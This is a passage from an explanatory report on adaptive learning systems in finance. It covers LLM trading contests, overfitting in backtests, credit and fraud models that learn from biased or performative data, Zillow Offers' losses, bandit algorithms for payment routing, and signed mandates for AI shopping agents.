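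A fixed rule can also include a tolerance for small mismatches, for example by trading only when the holding is more than 500 shares away from its target. A learning system that beats the textbook rule may only have learned to do the same. To show that learning was worth the effort, it has to beat a fixed rule with a well-chosen tolerance.

Learning from live results is especially slow in hedging. A three-month option gives one final outcome per quarter, and the crashes that matter most may not occur for years. A bank would therefore train its hedging policy in a simulator, which has to include realistic crashes.

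There are good reasons to expect that learning could help with both market making and hedging. Showing that it does would require comparing it with tuned fixed rules, with all trading costs included.

### LLM agents in trading contests

LLM agents usually take on the harder job of deciding what to buy and when. Alpha Arena, a contest by the start-up Nof1, let eight leading models do this. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four separate competitions, with $10,000 each per competition. Conditions differed between competitions, and one involved high leverage. Together the models lost about a third of their capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable.

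Trading too often was one of the problems. Under the same instructions, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades while Grok 4.20, the best performer, made 158. If each trade were worth $2,000 and cost 0.05%, Qwen's trades would cost about $1,400, or 14% of its starting money, and Grok's about $160. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also said the models mistime their trades and choose the wrong position sizes.

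Two weeks is too short to identify a good trader. Even a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many funds would be happy with, has only about a 58% chance of making money in any two-week period. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini also bet on falling ones, so the direction of the market could decide which of them looked more skilful. But the size of the combined loss is hard to explain as ordinary bad luck with cautious positions, which suggests that the agents took too much risk or paid too much in costs.

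Bloomberg also cites the blog Flat Circle's tally of 11 contests and similar tests. At least one model made a profit in every one, but the median model did so in only two. Having a winner each time is very weak evidence of skill, because if eight models with no skill each had an independent 50% chance of a profit, at least one would be profitable more than 99% of the time.

These contests test whether LLM agents can trade, but they don't isolate the effect of letting an agent change its strategy. The closest evidence on that is still Zhao and colleagues' month-long comparison of agents with and without memory.

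### Why historical tests flatter adaptive strategies

When a firm picks the best of many strategies, luck helps determine the winner. Suppose the firm tests 100 strategies on one year of data, and all of them have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their measured Sharpe ratios will vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1. On average, the best of the 100 will have a measured Sharpe ratio of 2.5. If its annual volatility is 10%, that is a profit of about 25%, but its expected profit for the next year is zero before costs.

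| Worthless strategies tried | Average best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Average best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

These figures are for independent strategies. Similar strategies tend to do well or badly together, so the best of 100 close variants would look less impressive, but it would still look better than it is.

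Adaptive strategies are especially prone to overfitting in backtests because they have so many settings. Three learning rates, four sets of inputs, three rewards and three retraining schedules make 108 versions. *MadEvolve* automates this kind of search by rewriting code and keeping whatever scores best in a backtest. LLMs have also made each attempt much faster. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* reports a claim by the investment firm Man Group that its AlphaGPT system produced dozens of viable ideas in minutes. AlphaGPT applies statistical tests, but they only protect the firm if they account for every idea the system tried, including those it discarded.

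The usual protection against overfitting is to set some data aside and test on it once, after choosing the strategy. If a team looks at the result, changes the strategy and tests again on the same data, that data becomes part of the search for a strategy.

Future information can also leak into a test by accident. Neural networks often need their inputs on a common scale, so a programmer might convert each price to a number between 0 for the day's low and 1 for the day's high. An input of 1 at 11 a.m. then tells the learner that the price won't go any higher that day. *RL-Exec* avoids one version of this error by scaling its February test data with figures from the January training data. The problem is harder to fix with an LLM, because its training data may include accounts of the test period. An agent that appears to predict a bank failure may be recalling it from those accounts. Hiding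 dates and company names helps a little, but a safer test uses only events after the model's training data ends.

The third problem is that replaying recorded prices, as the PACE test did, leaves out price impact. Nevmyvaka and colleagues ignored the learner's effect on the market in training but accounted for part of it in testing, where their simulator removed the offers that the learner's orders used up. The other recorded orders still arrived as if the learner had not traded.

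*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that responds to the learner's orders. It treats the offers at each price as a queue. New offers, cancellations and trades arrive at rates that depend on the length of the queue, and the price can move when a queue empties. The settings come from trading in France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. With prices moving in steps of one cent, the paper's formulas imply that an order which buys everything at the best ask raises the midpoint by about 0.8 cents on average, and that the next change in the order book reverses about 0.1 cents of this. A program that keeps buying therefore pays more because of its earlier orders, while a simple replay of past data would let it buy again at the recorded price. The learner beat standard execution methods in this simulator, which is better evidence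 than a win in a market that never reacts, though the simulator still has to resemble the market where the firm will trade.

### What firms say they use, and what traders expect

At least one firm, Ai Funds, says its AI agent, BAILA, autonomously manages an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares people can trade like those of a company). In The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, the firm's chief executive, Tal Schwartz, says that the AI makes the decisions and doesn't just assist a manager. This doesn't show that the decisions are good. The fund's returns will be a better test than most backtests, because investors can compare them with an index fund's returns after fees, but it will take years for that comparison to mean much.

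Amateurs can also build autonomous trading systems. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building an LLM system that bets on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. He gives no profit figures, but cites a report that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the prediction market Polymarket are bots. That count leaves out the bots that lost money.

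The large banks describe a more limited use. UBS told Anand and Bautzer, in *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*, that its agents can carry out trades once a financial adviser and client have chosen them. Bloomberg reports that financial firms generally keep a person involved when real money is at stake, even where LLMs do much of the research.

Traders don't expect this to change soon. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in saying so, just as Ai Funds has an interest in selling its fund. But Don Cody, who runs an investment firm and uses AI for research, similarly told The Daily Upside that AI can create a hundred strategies in a day but can't identify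 which one will survive a kind of market nobody has seen before.

### Where adaptation has been shown to help

The best evidence that adaptive systems beat fixed rules comes from executing large orders. The goal there is clear, results arrive within minutes or hours, and the system can improve on a preset trading schedule by responding to liquidity. In market making and hedging, the case for adaptive systems still depends on whether they can beat well-tuned fixed rules. Results from public contests mostly suggest that LLM agents that choose their own trades lose money.

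Even the execution results mostly show the value of policies that were frozen after training. Nevmyvaka and colleagues tested frozen policies, as did Macrì and Lillo, so their gains don't show that a system should keep learning while it trades. To test that, a firm would need to run two versions of the same learned policy, one frozen and one still updating, on the same kind of orders over the same months. If the updating version didn't do better, the firm could keep the frozen one, which is much easier to approve.

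## How do adaptive systems judge credit and fraud risk?

Credit and fraud systems get feedback more slowly than trading programs, which learn within minutes what price they got. A lender that approves a two-year loan may wait a year or more to learn whether the borrower will repay, and a bank may not learn that a card was stolen until the customer reads a statement. Credit and fraud systems therefore learn from old results, and they never receive the results of many of their decisions.

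The traditional credit tool is a scorecard. With a simple one, a lender might give 40 points for owning a home, 30 for five years in the same job and 50 for never missing a payment, and approve anyone with at least 80. Statisticians usually fit the points to past loans, but the table then stays the same until people replace it. An adaptive lender instead adds newly finished loans to its training data each month and refits its model, revising how much each fact counts. It might therefore accept an applicant in March and reject someone with the same details in June.

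Banks often use written rules and learned models together against fraud. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one their industrial partner runs. The card terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and then a few written rules block obvious frauds. More rules score the payments that get through. For example, a rule might give 0.95 to a purchase made within an hour of another on a different continent. These rules only catch tricks that investigators already know. A learned model also scores each payment and can pick up combinations that nobody has noticed. Investigators can't edit the model by hand, so the firm changes it by retraining, usually at the end of each day.

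### Results that arrive late

The daily retraining uses very little fresh information because investigators have time to check only a few cards. They phone the owners of the most suspicious ones and record whether each payment was genuine. For the rest, the firm waits, often for about a month, and then counts every payment the customer hasn't disputed as genuine. If both the bank and the customer miss a fraud, it enters the training data as a genuine payment, and the model learns to let similar frauds through.

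Pooling investigators' recent answers with older labels would let the many old labels outweigh the few recent ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model only on the recent answers and another only on the older, more complete data, then averaged their fraud probabilities. They tested this on more than 75 million online card payments from a three-year period, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Their main measure was the share of truly compromised cards among those investigators had time to check. They report that keeping the labels apart worked both for a single model trained on a moving window of days and for a group of models that each learned from one day.

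The delay in lending is much longer. If a lender waits for two-year loans to finish, its newest training data comes from people who applied two years ago. It can learn sooner from early signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but these are less reliable. Setting a trading program's learning rate involves the same trade-off between speed and noise.

The US company Upstart uses models that approve and price loans for banks and investors and react quickly to signs of economic stress. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), it had data on 98 million repayments, with about 105,000 more due each day. In the third quarter of 2025, its models detected signs of stress, which soon faded, and responded by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. At the earlier rate, the same applications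 would have produced roughly 69,000 more loans.

Upstart (2025) said in its results that its platform was "performing exactly as designed". On the call, its chief executive, David Girouard, said the model was "maybe overreacting", and added that this was better than underreacting. These descriptions can both be true, because a system designed to respond quickly will sometimes respond to noise. The chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed part of the swing to sampling variance and said a new calibration method should cut the unwanted monthly changes by about half. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported a 14.8% fall in the share price, and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called the company's explanation confusing.

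Upstart can eventually check how loans turned out only for the ones it made, so it may never know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Learning only from the people who got a loan

Here is an invented example of how this can go wrong. A bank receives 30,000 credit applications a year. It accepts people who recently started a job only if they have large savings, because new employees lose their jobs more often and savings would let them keep making payments.

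| Applicants | Number per year | Bank's decision | True default rate | Defaults the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-held job, large savings | 5,000 | Accept | 3% | 150 |
| Long-held job, small savings | 20,000 | Accept | 3% | 600 |
| New job, large savings | 1,000 | Accept | 3% | 30 |
| New job, small savings | 4,000 | Reject | 18% | None |

The bank then trains a model on the loans it made. In that data, neither new employees nor people with small savings default more often than other borrowers. The model therefore gives no weight to either fact and accepts all 4,000 people in the last row. A more flexible model could represent the danger of having a new job and small savings together, but it would have no examples to learn it from.

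Suppose each repaid loan earns $600 and each default costs $6,000. The model predicts 120 defaults among the 4,000 loans, which would give the bank a profit of about $1.6 million. Instead, 720 people default and the bank loses about $2.4 million, more than a fifth of the profit on its other loans. If most defaults come late in the first year, the bank will have made nearly all of these loans before it sees the problem.

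Retraining then corrects the model, but perhaps not permanently. If the bank trains only on the latest three years of loans, the 720 defaults will eventually drop out of the data. By then the bank will have been rejecting this group for years, so no newer defaults will have replaced them, and the model can make the same mistake again.

An ordinary test before release won't catch the error, because the test loans also come from people the bank accepted. In a simulation by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024), testing a model on accepted applicants gave an estimated default rate of about 1.4% among the borrowers it selected. When the model selected from a representative set of new applicants, about 21% defaulted.

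The most direct remedy is to lend to a few people at random. Our bank could accept 5% of the new employees with small savings, which is 200 people a year. At an average loss of $588 per loan, this would cost about $118,000. About 36 of them would probably default, and a 95% confidence interval for the default rate would run from roughly 13% to 23%. Lending to this group is unprofitable if more than about 9% default, so the bank could be confident that it would lose money. With only 50 loans, the cost would fall to about $29,000, but the interval would run from 7% to 29% and the bank couldn't be sure. Borrowers who default would also damage their credit records.

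*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that a lender has to fund high-risk applicants it would normally refuse in order to learn whether they would repay. Lending to gain this information is a form of exploration, and few researchers have had data from such loans.

A cheaper approach is reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved and adds those estimates to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways to correct for the missing applicants on data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. Only four of the nine ranked ahead of ignoring the rejected applicants. Assuming that all rejected applicants would have defaulted did worst. The researchers' own method did best, cutting the default rate among selected borrowers from 23.9% to 22.1%.

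Kozodoi and colleagues got better results from correcting how the model was tested than from correcting the model itself. Their evaluation method assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome based on the existing model's estimate of the odds, repeats this many times, and averages the results. This cut the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimate that using the method to decide how many people to accept would raise profit by about 8%. Three of them worked at Monedo during the research, and the data come from one lender, but because some loans were granted at random, the evidence is stronger than most studies of rejected applicants offer.

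Fraud teams have the same gap in their data, because investigators check the riskiest cards and learn little about ordinary payments. Checking some payments at random would help the model learn, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider it impractical because each random check takes time away from investigating a payment that is probably fraudulent.

### When predictions change behaviour

A model's prediction can also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank decides that a customer is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. The bank's next model is then trained on defaults that the bank's own interest rates helped to cause.

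Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the population that results from using them. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average error ℓ on the population that the previous settings produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for a group of borrowers and sets their interest rate accordingly. Without extra interest, 4% would default, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true rate. If the bank predicts 4%, then 6% default. It retrains and predicts 6%, and 7% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 7.5%, then 7.75%, and eventually settles at 8%.

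If each predicted point instead adds 1.2 points, the predictions go from 4% to 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and keep rising until the bank stops lending to the group. Retraining makes the problem worse here, even though each new model fits the latest data perfectly.

The general result is that retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. With squared error, as in the bank example, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. Retraining therefore settles when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to settle if any of their conditions doesn't hold.

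A stable model may still be bad for the bank and its customers. At 8%, the prediction is exactly right, but half the defaults come from the interest rate the bank set because of it. A lower interest rate might have been more profitable. Retraining won't reveal this, because the data will always match the prediction. To find out, the bank would have to charge some customers a lower rate and compare the results.

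Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with real credit records from 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could adjust three of their ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer, but the adjustments didn't affect whether they would default. The model stopped changing within a few rounds of retraining when adjusting was hard, but kept changing when it was easy. The researchers chose how applicants would respond, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, which would not hold in a recession.

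*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of later work, reports that several learners retraining at once can also settle, again under conditions that limit how strongly the population responds.

### Fraudsters respond on purpose

Thieves look for whatever the model misses, so their response usually has the opposite effect from borrowers'. When a bank predicts more fraud in one kind of payment, it checks those payments more closely and thieves go elsewhere. They come back when the bank predicts less fraud and relaxes its checks. Suppose the number of frauds per 1,000 gift-card purchases is 11 minus 1.2 times the number the bank predicts. A prediction of 5 would be right. But if the bank first predicts 4, it finds 6.2 frauds. If it then uses each result as its next prediction, it predicts 6.2 and finds 3.6, then predicts 3.6 and finds 6.7, moving further from 5 each time.

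Smaller updates would fix this. If the bank moves its prediction only halfway toward the latest result, the predictions go from 4 to 5.1 to 4.99 and settle. The same change wouldn't help the lender whose predictions kept rising, because smaller steps would still move them in the wrong direction. So a firm needs to know how people respond to its model before it can choose how fast to update it.

Fraudsters can invent methods that don't appear in a model's training data. An investigator who spots a new method can write a rule against it the same day, while the model may need a month of confirmed cases to learn it. The model can then catch later variations that the rule misses.

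### Do updated models do better?

Recent comparisons favour updating models, but they overstate how clear the advantage is. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used about 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on those issued before 2010, then compared four ways of maintaining it over the next nine years. The main measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

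| Policy | Average AUC | Average error in predicted probabilities | Updates in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | None |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 recalibrations |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 9 retrainings |
| Update only when warning signs appear | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations |

Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers. The selective policy monitors changes in the applicants and drops in accuracy. With a single retraining, it achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from retraining every year. Retraining less often is attractive to lenders because each new model may need approval from risk committees and regulators.

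But Rahman and Tabassum chose the selective policy's triggers after comparing many versions on the same nine years, so its result probably benefits from luck. The model that never changed was trained on only two and a half years of early loans, and some of its disadvantage may come from too little data. The study also trained models on loans whose outcomes a lender would not yet have known. The model for 2015 used loans issued up to the end of 2014, but a loan issued that December could barely have missed a payment by January. A real lender would have had to retrain on older loans and would probably have gained less.

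Recalibrating the model every year improved its probabilities on average, but made its performance vary more from year to year than leaving it unchanged. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the recalibration was fitting short-term noise. With only nine yearly results, the uncertainty ranges for steadiness overlap across all the policies.

The evidence on fraud detection is weaker. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a method that flags unusual transactions without needing fraud labels. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses frauds or raises false alarms. Over four periods, the F1 of a model that never changed fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but their scores also fell, and the best in the last period was 0.22.

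The model retrained on third-period data had the best score in both the first and last periods. The first-period transactions were older than its training data, so its advantage there can't have come from keeping up with change. The third period may have provided better training examples. Fraud also became rarer over the four periods, which tends to lower F1 even if a model is equally good at telling fraud from honest payments.

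Retraining can also change how much each input contributes to a model's scores. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measured these contributions to fraud scores from month to month. For fraudulent payments, they shifted by 0.057 on the study's scale when only the data changed, and by 0.074 when the model was retrained. A firm that has to explain its decisions, as lenders often do by law, may therefore need to recheck its explanations after each update.

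### Zillow Offers

Learning outcomes late and only for some cases can also hurt a company that sets prices. Zillow, a US property-listing company, started Zillow Offers in 2018. An algorithm estimated what a home was worth, and Zillow bought it, repaired it and tried to resell it within months. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the program. Michigan Public (2021) reported that in the third quarter alone Zillow bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million on the program, or about $31,000 for each home it bought. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) puts the losses for 2021 at roughly $500 million.

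US home prices rose by a record 19.9% in the year to August 2021, and then growth began to slow, according to Fortune (2021). Bank of America figures in another Fortune (2021) article show that demand cooled quickly. In May, sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48% higher than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3%.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. Two weeks earlier, the company had instead attributed its pause in purchases to a backlog of renovations caused by shortages of labour and supplies, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*. Slow renovations are costly, and they also leave the company holding homes for longer while prices may fall.

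Zillow's managers also chose to buy more homes. Fortune (2022) reports that the company sharply increased its buying after a record profit in early 2021, when analysts say its algorithm was already struggling to predict prices. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a press investigation, says Zillow had been behind on its purchase target and by the summer was paying too much for too many homes. But the prices were clearly a problem too. The National Association of Realtors reports that a KeyBanc analyst who examined 650 of the homes told MarketWatch that most of Zillow's recent purchases were worth less than it had paid.

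A home-buying algorithm can consistently overpay even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose it values half of all $300,000 homes $15,000 too high and the other half $15,000 too low. Owners who get a low offer sell to someone else, so the company overpays by $15,000 on nearly every home it buys. While prices rise by 19.9% a year, a home gains about $14,000 in three months, which offsets almost all of the overpayment. When prices stop rising, the full loss appears on every unsold home at once.

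Public evidence doesn't show how much of Zillow's loss came from its price estimates and how much from the decision to buy so many homes. The two factors multiply, so overpaying by $15,000 per home costs $7.5 million on 500 homes and about $145 million on 9,680. Faster retraining would have helped only a little, because the clearest evidence of overpaying came from resales, and Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold. Limiting purchases until more of the earlier homes had sold would have let the algorithm learn from its mistakes while the losses were still small.

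## How do adaptive systems route and make payments?

A learning system gets feedback much faster from payments than from loans, because a bank approves or declines a card within seconds. A large online shop also takes thousands of payments a day, so it loses little when the system makes one bad choice. Software that decides how to send each payment can therefore keep learning while it operates, which most of the trading systems described earlier don't do.

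### What happens when a customer pays

When a customer enters card details on a website, the shop sends a payment request to a gateway, which passes it to a payment processor. The processor sends it over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the balance and the risk of fraud, approves or declines the payment, and sends its answer back along the same path.

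Larger shops have contracts with several payment gateways and can choose among them. *An AI-powered Smart Routing Solution for Payment Systems* (2021) notes that gateways have different success rates. Its routing system ranks the available routes by how likely they are to work, using each gateway's past success rate, downtime and other data.

If a payment fails on the first route, the shop can try again. Stripe's *What is dynamic payment routing?* describes an engine that moves to the next processor on its list after a timeout or a technical decline. Retrying is pointless if the bank has reported the card stolen. After a timeout, a retry may charge the customer twice unless the software can recognise both attempts as the same purchase. For subscriptions, a system can also learn when to retry, since a card declined for insufficient funds on the 28th may work on the 1st.

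The shop can sometimes choose whether to ask for extra authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. This stops many thieves, but some honest customers abandon the purchase. Suppose 5% of honest customers do, each sale earns the shop $20, and each fraud costs it $100. Even if the code stopped every fraud, asking for it would make the shop money only if the chance of fraud was above about 1%. A model can estimate that chance for each payment, though the law or the card's issuer may require a check anyway.

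### Routing as a bandit problem

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines has to find out which pays best while spending as little as possible on the others. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the study of such problems to the 1930s.

In a bandit model of payment routing, each route is a slot machine, and the reward is 1 if the payment succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system can learn whether a failed payment would have succeeded on another route only by retrying it. One customer's payment rarely affects the next, so the system doesn't need to estimate future rewards, as Q-learning does. Retries fit this model less well because a failed attempt can change the chance that the next one succeeds.

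Thompson sampling is a popular way to solve bandit problems. For each route, the system counts *s* successes and *f* failures. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After some payments, the probability it gives to a success rate θ is proportional to

$$\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}$$

This is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. It is wide when the route has carried few payments and narrows as results come in. For each new payment, the system does the following:

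1. It draws one random success rate from each route's distribution.
2. It sends the payment by the route with the highest draw.
3. It adds the result to that route's successes or failures.

Suppose route A has 90 approvals in 100 attempts and route B has 8 in 10. A's success rate probably lies between 83% and 94%, but B's could be from about 48% to 94%, because ten payments are too few for a precise estimate. When the system randomly draws a plausible success rate for each route, A's is usually higher, but B's is higher for about 12% of payments.

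Those payments test B without anyone having to set an exploration rate. If B turns out to be better than A, its draws will win more often and it will receive most of the payments. If B instead reaches 80 approvals in 100 payments, its chance of being chosen drops to about one in forty.

### When the best route breaks

A long record of success can make a system slow to switch away from a failing route. Suppose route A has an outage and every payment through it fails. With A's short record, its estimated success rate drops below B's after 20 failures in a row. But if the shop has been running for months, and A has 90,000 approvals in 100,000 attempts while B has 8,000 in 10,000, A's estimate stays above B's until about 12,500 payments have failed. At ten payments a second, that takes about 21 minutes.

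The counts give a payment from last month the same weight as one from a minute ago. To discount old results, systems usually multiply both of a route's counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new result. The table shows how this changes the response to an outage when a route normally approves 90% of payments and the alternative approves 80%.

| Multiplier for old results | Payments the system effectively remembers | Typical error in the estimate before the outage | Failures in a row before the estimate drops below 80% |
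|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 15 points | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 points | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 points | 12 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 118 |
| No discounting | 100,000 | 0.1 points | 12,500 |

A system with a very short memory reacts to ordinary declines as if they were outages. With a multiplier of 0.6, one decline from a customer with an empty account cuts the route's estimated success rate from 90% to 54%. Choosing the multiplier involves the same trade-off as choosing a learning rate, and 0.99 looks like a sensible compromise here.

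The system also has to detect when A recovers. If it discounts old results only for the route it has just used, A's bad record doesn't change while payments go to B. If it discounts old results for every route as time passes, its estimate of A gradually becomes less certain, and it tries A again.

### A live test on 240 million payments

In *Maximizing Success Rate of Payment Routing using Non-stationary Bandits* (2023), Chaudhary, Rai and Gupta report a large controlled test at Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company where two of them worked. They tuned several bandit methods in a simulator using payments from December 2022, then ran the best three live for 60 days in April and May 2023, on about 240 million payments.

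The software randomly assigned each payment to one of four methods. About 10% of payments went to the company's existing written rules, and about 30% to each of the three bandits. Random assignment gives much stronger evidence than comparing one month with the next, because all four methods had the same customers and outages.

One of the bandits used Thompson sampling with a multiplier of 0.6, the shortest memory in the table. Another tried gateways at random at a fixed rate. The best was a sliding-window method that looks only at the latest 200 payments. It gives each gateway a score of

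$$\text{recent success rate} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of recent payments through that gateway and *c* sets how much to explore. A gateway with few recent payments gets a bigger bonus, so the system tries it again. The formula printed in the paper counts the latest 200 payments through each gateway separately, which would give every established gateway the same bonus. The standard version counts the latest 200 across all gateways.

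Over one month, the sliding-window method raised the success rate by 0.92% compared with the written rules. Chaudhary and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the rules succeeded 80% of the time, an increase in percentage points would mean 9,200 extra successful payments per million, while a relative increase would mean 7,360. Each group had millions of payments, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement reached 10% during serious gateway problems, so much of the benefit may have come from reacting to these problems faster than the rules did.

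Dream11 ran this test on its own system, and its payment traffic is unusual. Volume can rise to 100 times its normal level, and results take 15 to 30 seconds to come back. At 10,000 payments a second, the system sends at least 150,000 payments before the first result arrives. The simulator used for tuning returned results instantly, which probably favoured methods that rely only on very recent results. A shop with steadier traffic and reliable gateways might gain much less.

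Other companies sell similar routing to merchants. Juspay, an Indian payments company, contrasts written rules with a bandit algorithm that uses current success rates and allows for delayed results. Hyperswitch's *auth rate based routing* describes an open-source router that sends most traffic to the best recent processor and a smaller share to the others to keep its data current. These are vendors' descriptions of their own products. A merchant can measure its own gain only if it keeps a random share of its payments on the old rules, as Dream11 did.

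Merchants also give up some predictability. Juspay's *Dynamic Routing* tells them not to be surprised if the system picks a different gateway for a particular transaction. This is unavoidable with Thompson sampling, which uses a random draw to choose each route, so two identical payments a second apart can take different routes.

### Choosing what to reward

Dream11's bandits earned a reward for every successful payment, whatever it cost. Their success rate is therefore good evidence that customers could pay more reliably, but it doesn't show how much more money the company made.

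Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a shop earns $20 on each honest sale before payment fees and loses $100 on each fraud. It can send payments through two routes, and the looser one screens them less carefully.

| Per 1,000 attempted payments | Stricter route | Looser route |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payments | 900 | 920 |
| Frauds among them | 1 | 5 |
| Fee per approved payment | $1.00 | $1.50 |
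| Shop's profit | $16,980 | $16,420 |

A system rewarded for approvals learns to use the looser route, which costs the shop $560 per 1,000 attempts. If it can also decide when to ask for a code, it learns to skip the code whenever doing so raises approvals.

Rewarding profit would be better, but a system that keeps only the latest 200 payments will have discarded a fraudulent one long before the customer disputes it. The shop can instead subtract a fraud model's estimate of the expected loss from the reward at the time of payment. The router will then tend to favour any route where the model underestimates fraud.

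Some requirements work better as limits than as part of the reward. Dream11 has long-term contracts that require a minimum number of payments through each gateway, and each gateway can handle only a limited number per second. If a contract requires a shop to send 20% of its payments through a gateway that succeeds 5 percentage points less often, its overall success rate falls by 1 percentage point. That is about as much as Dream11's best bandit gained, so renegotiating a contract may raise the success rate as much as a better algorithm would.

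### When an LLM agent does the buying

A router decides how to carry out a payment that a customer has already approved. An LLM agent could also decide what to buy and when. In *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), says people have so far mainly used shopping agents for recommendations and then made the purchase themselves. Technology and payment companies are working to automate the purchase too, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge".

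Agents already start many payments in China. The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. That number doesn't measure how much the agents decided, since a customer may have named the item and confirmed the price. In the US, the broker Robinhood lets customers' agents spend on a credit card, according to the review.

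Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, presents a survey of 5,026 UK adults, in which 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations. This fell to 30% for AI that acts but asks permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acts alone on goals set in advance. Among people who already use AI, 28% were willing to use AI that acts alone in this way.

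People often say they would use a product and then don't, so these numbers are a rough guide to demand. Although 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong, only about two in five correctly identified what protection they have when they use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. The people most willing to delegate may not know what protection they would lose.

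Retailers aren't ready for AI agents either. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers. Far more of them believed agents were already buying from their companies than felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. Fraud models trained on human shoppers may also flag a fast, methodical agent as fraudulent.

### Recording what the customer authorised

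Existing payment checks are designed for a person who approves each payment as it happens, but an agent might act days after receiving its instructions. Agents are also likely to make more payments, faster and in smaller amounts, according to *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff. Asking a customer to approve each of thirty £3 purchases would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

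A mandate records what a customer has authorised an agent to do. Mills recommends that the FCA consider requiring mandates that firms can verify, with a defined scope, spending limits and a way for the customer to cancel. A mandate for pet supplies might let one named agent spend up to £40 per order and £100 a month, at approved shops, until the end of the year.

A digital signature can protect such a record. The customer's phone uses a secret key to produce a code from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if somebody has changed £100 to £1,000. When the agent places an order, it sends the mandate with the basket. The payment company then checks the signature, confirms that the customer hasn't cancelled, and compares the price with the remaining budget. As with trading limits, these checks should run outside the language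 model.

Within the mandate, the agent still decides which product to buy, from which approved shop, and when. A purchase can stay within the spending limits even if the agent misunderstood what the customer wanted. Mills warns that an agent with poor information about its customer's goals will "pursue the wrong objective competently".

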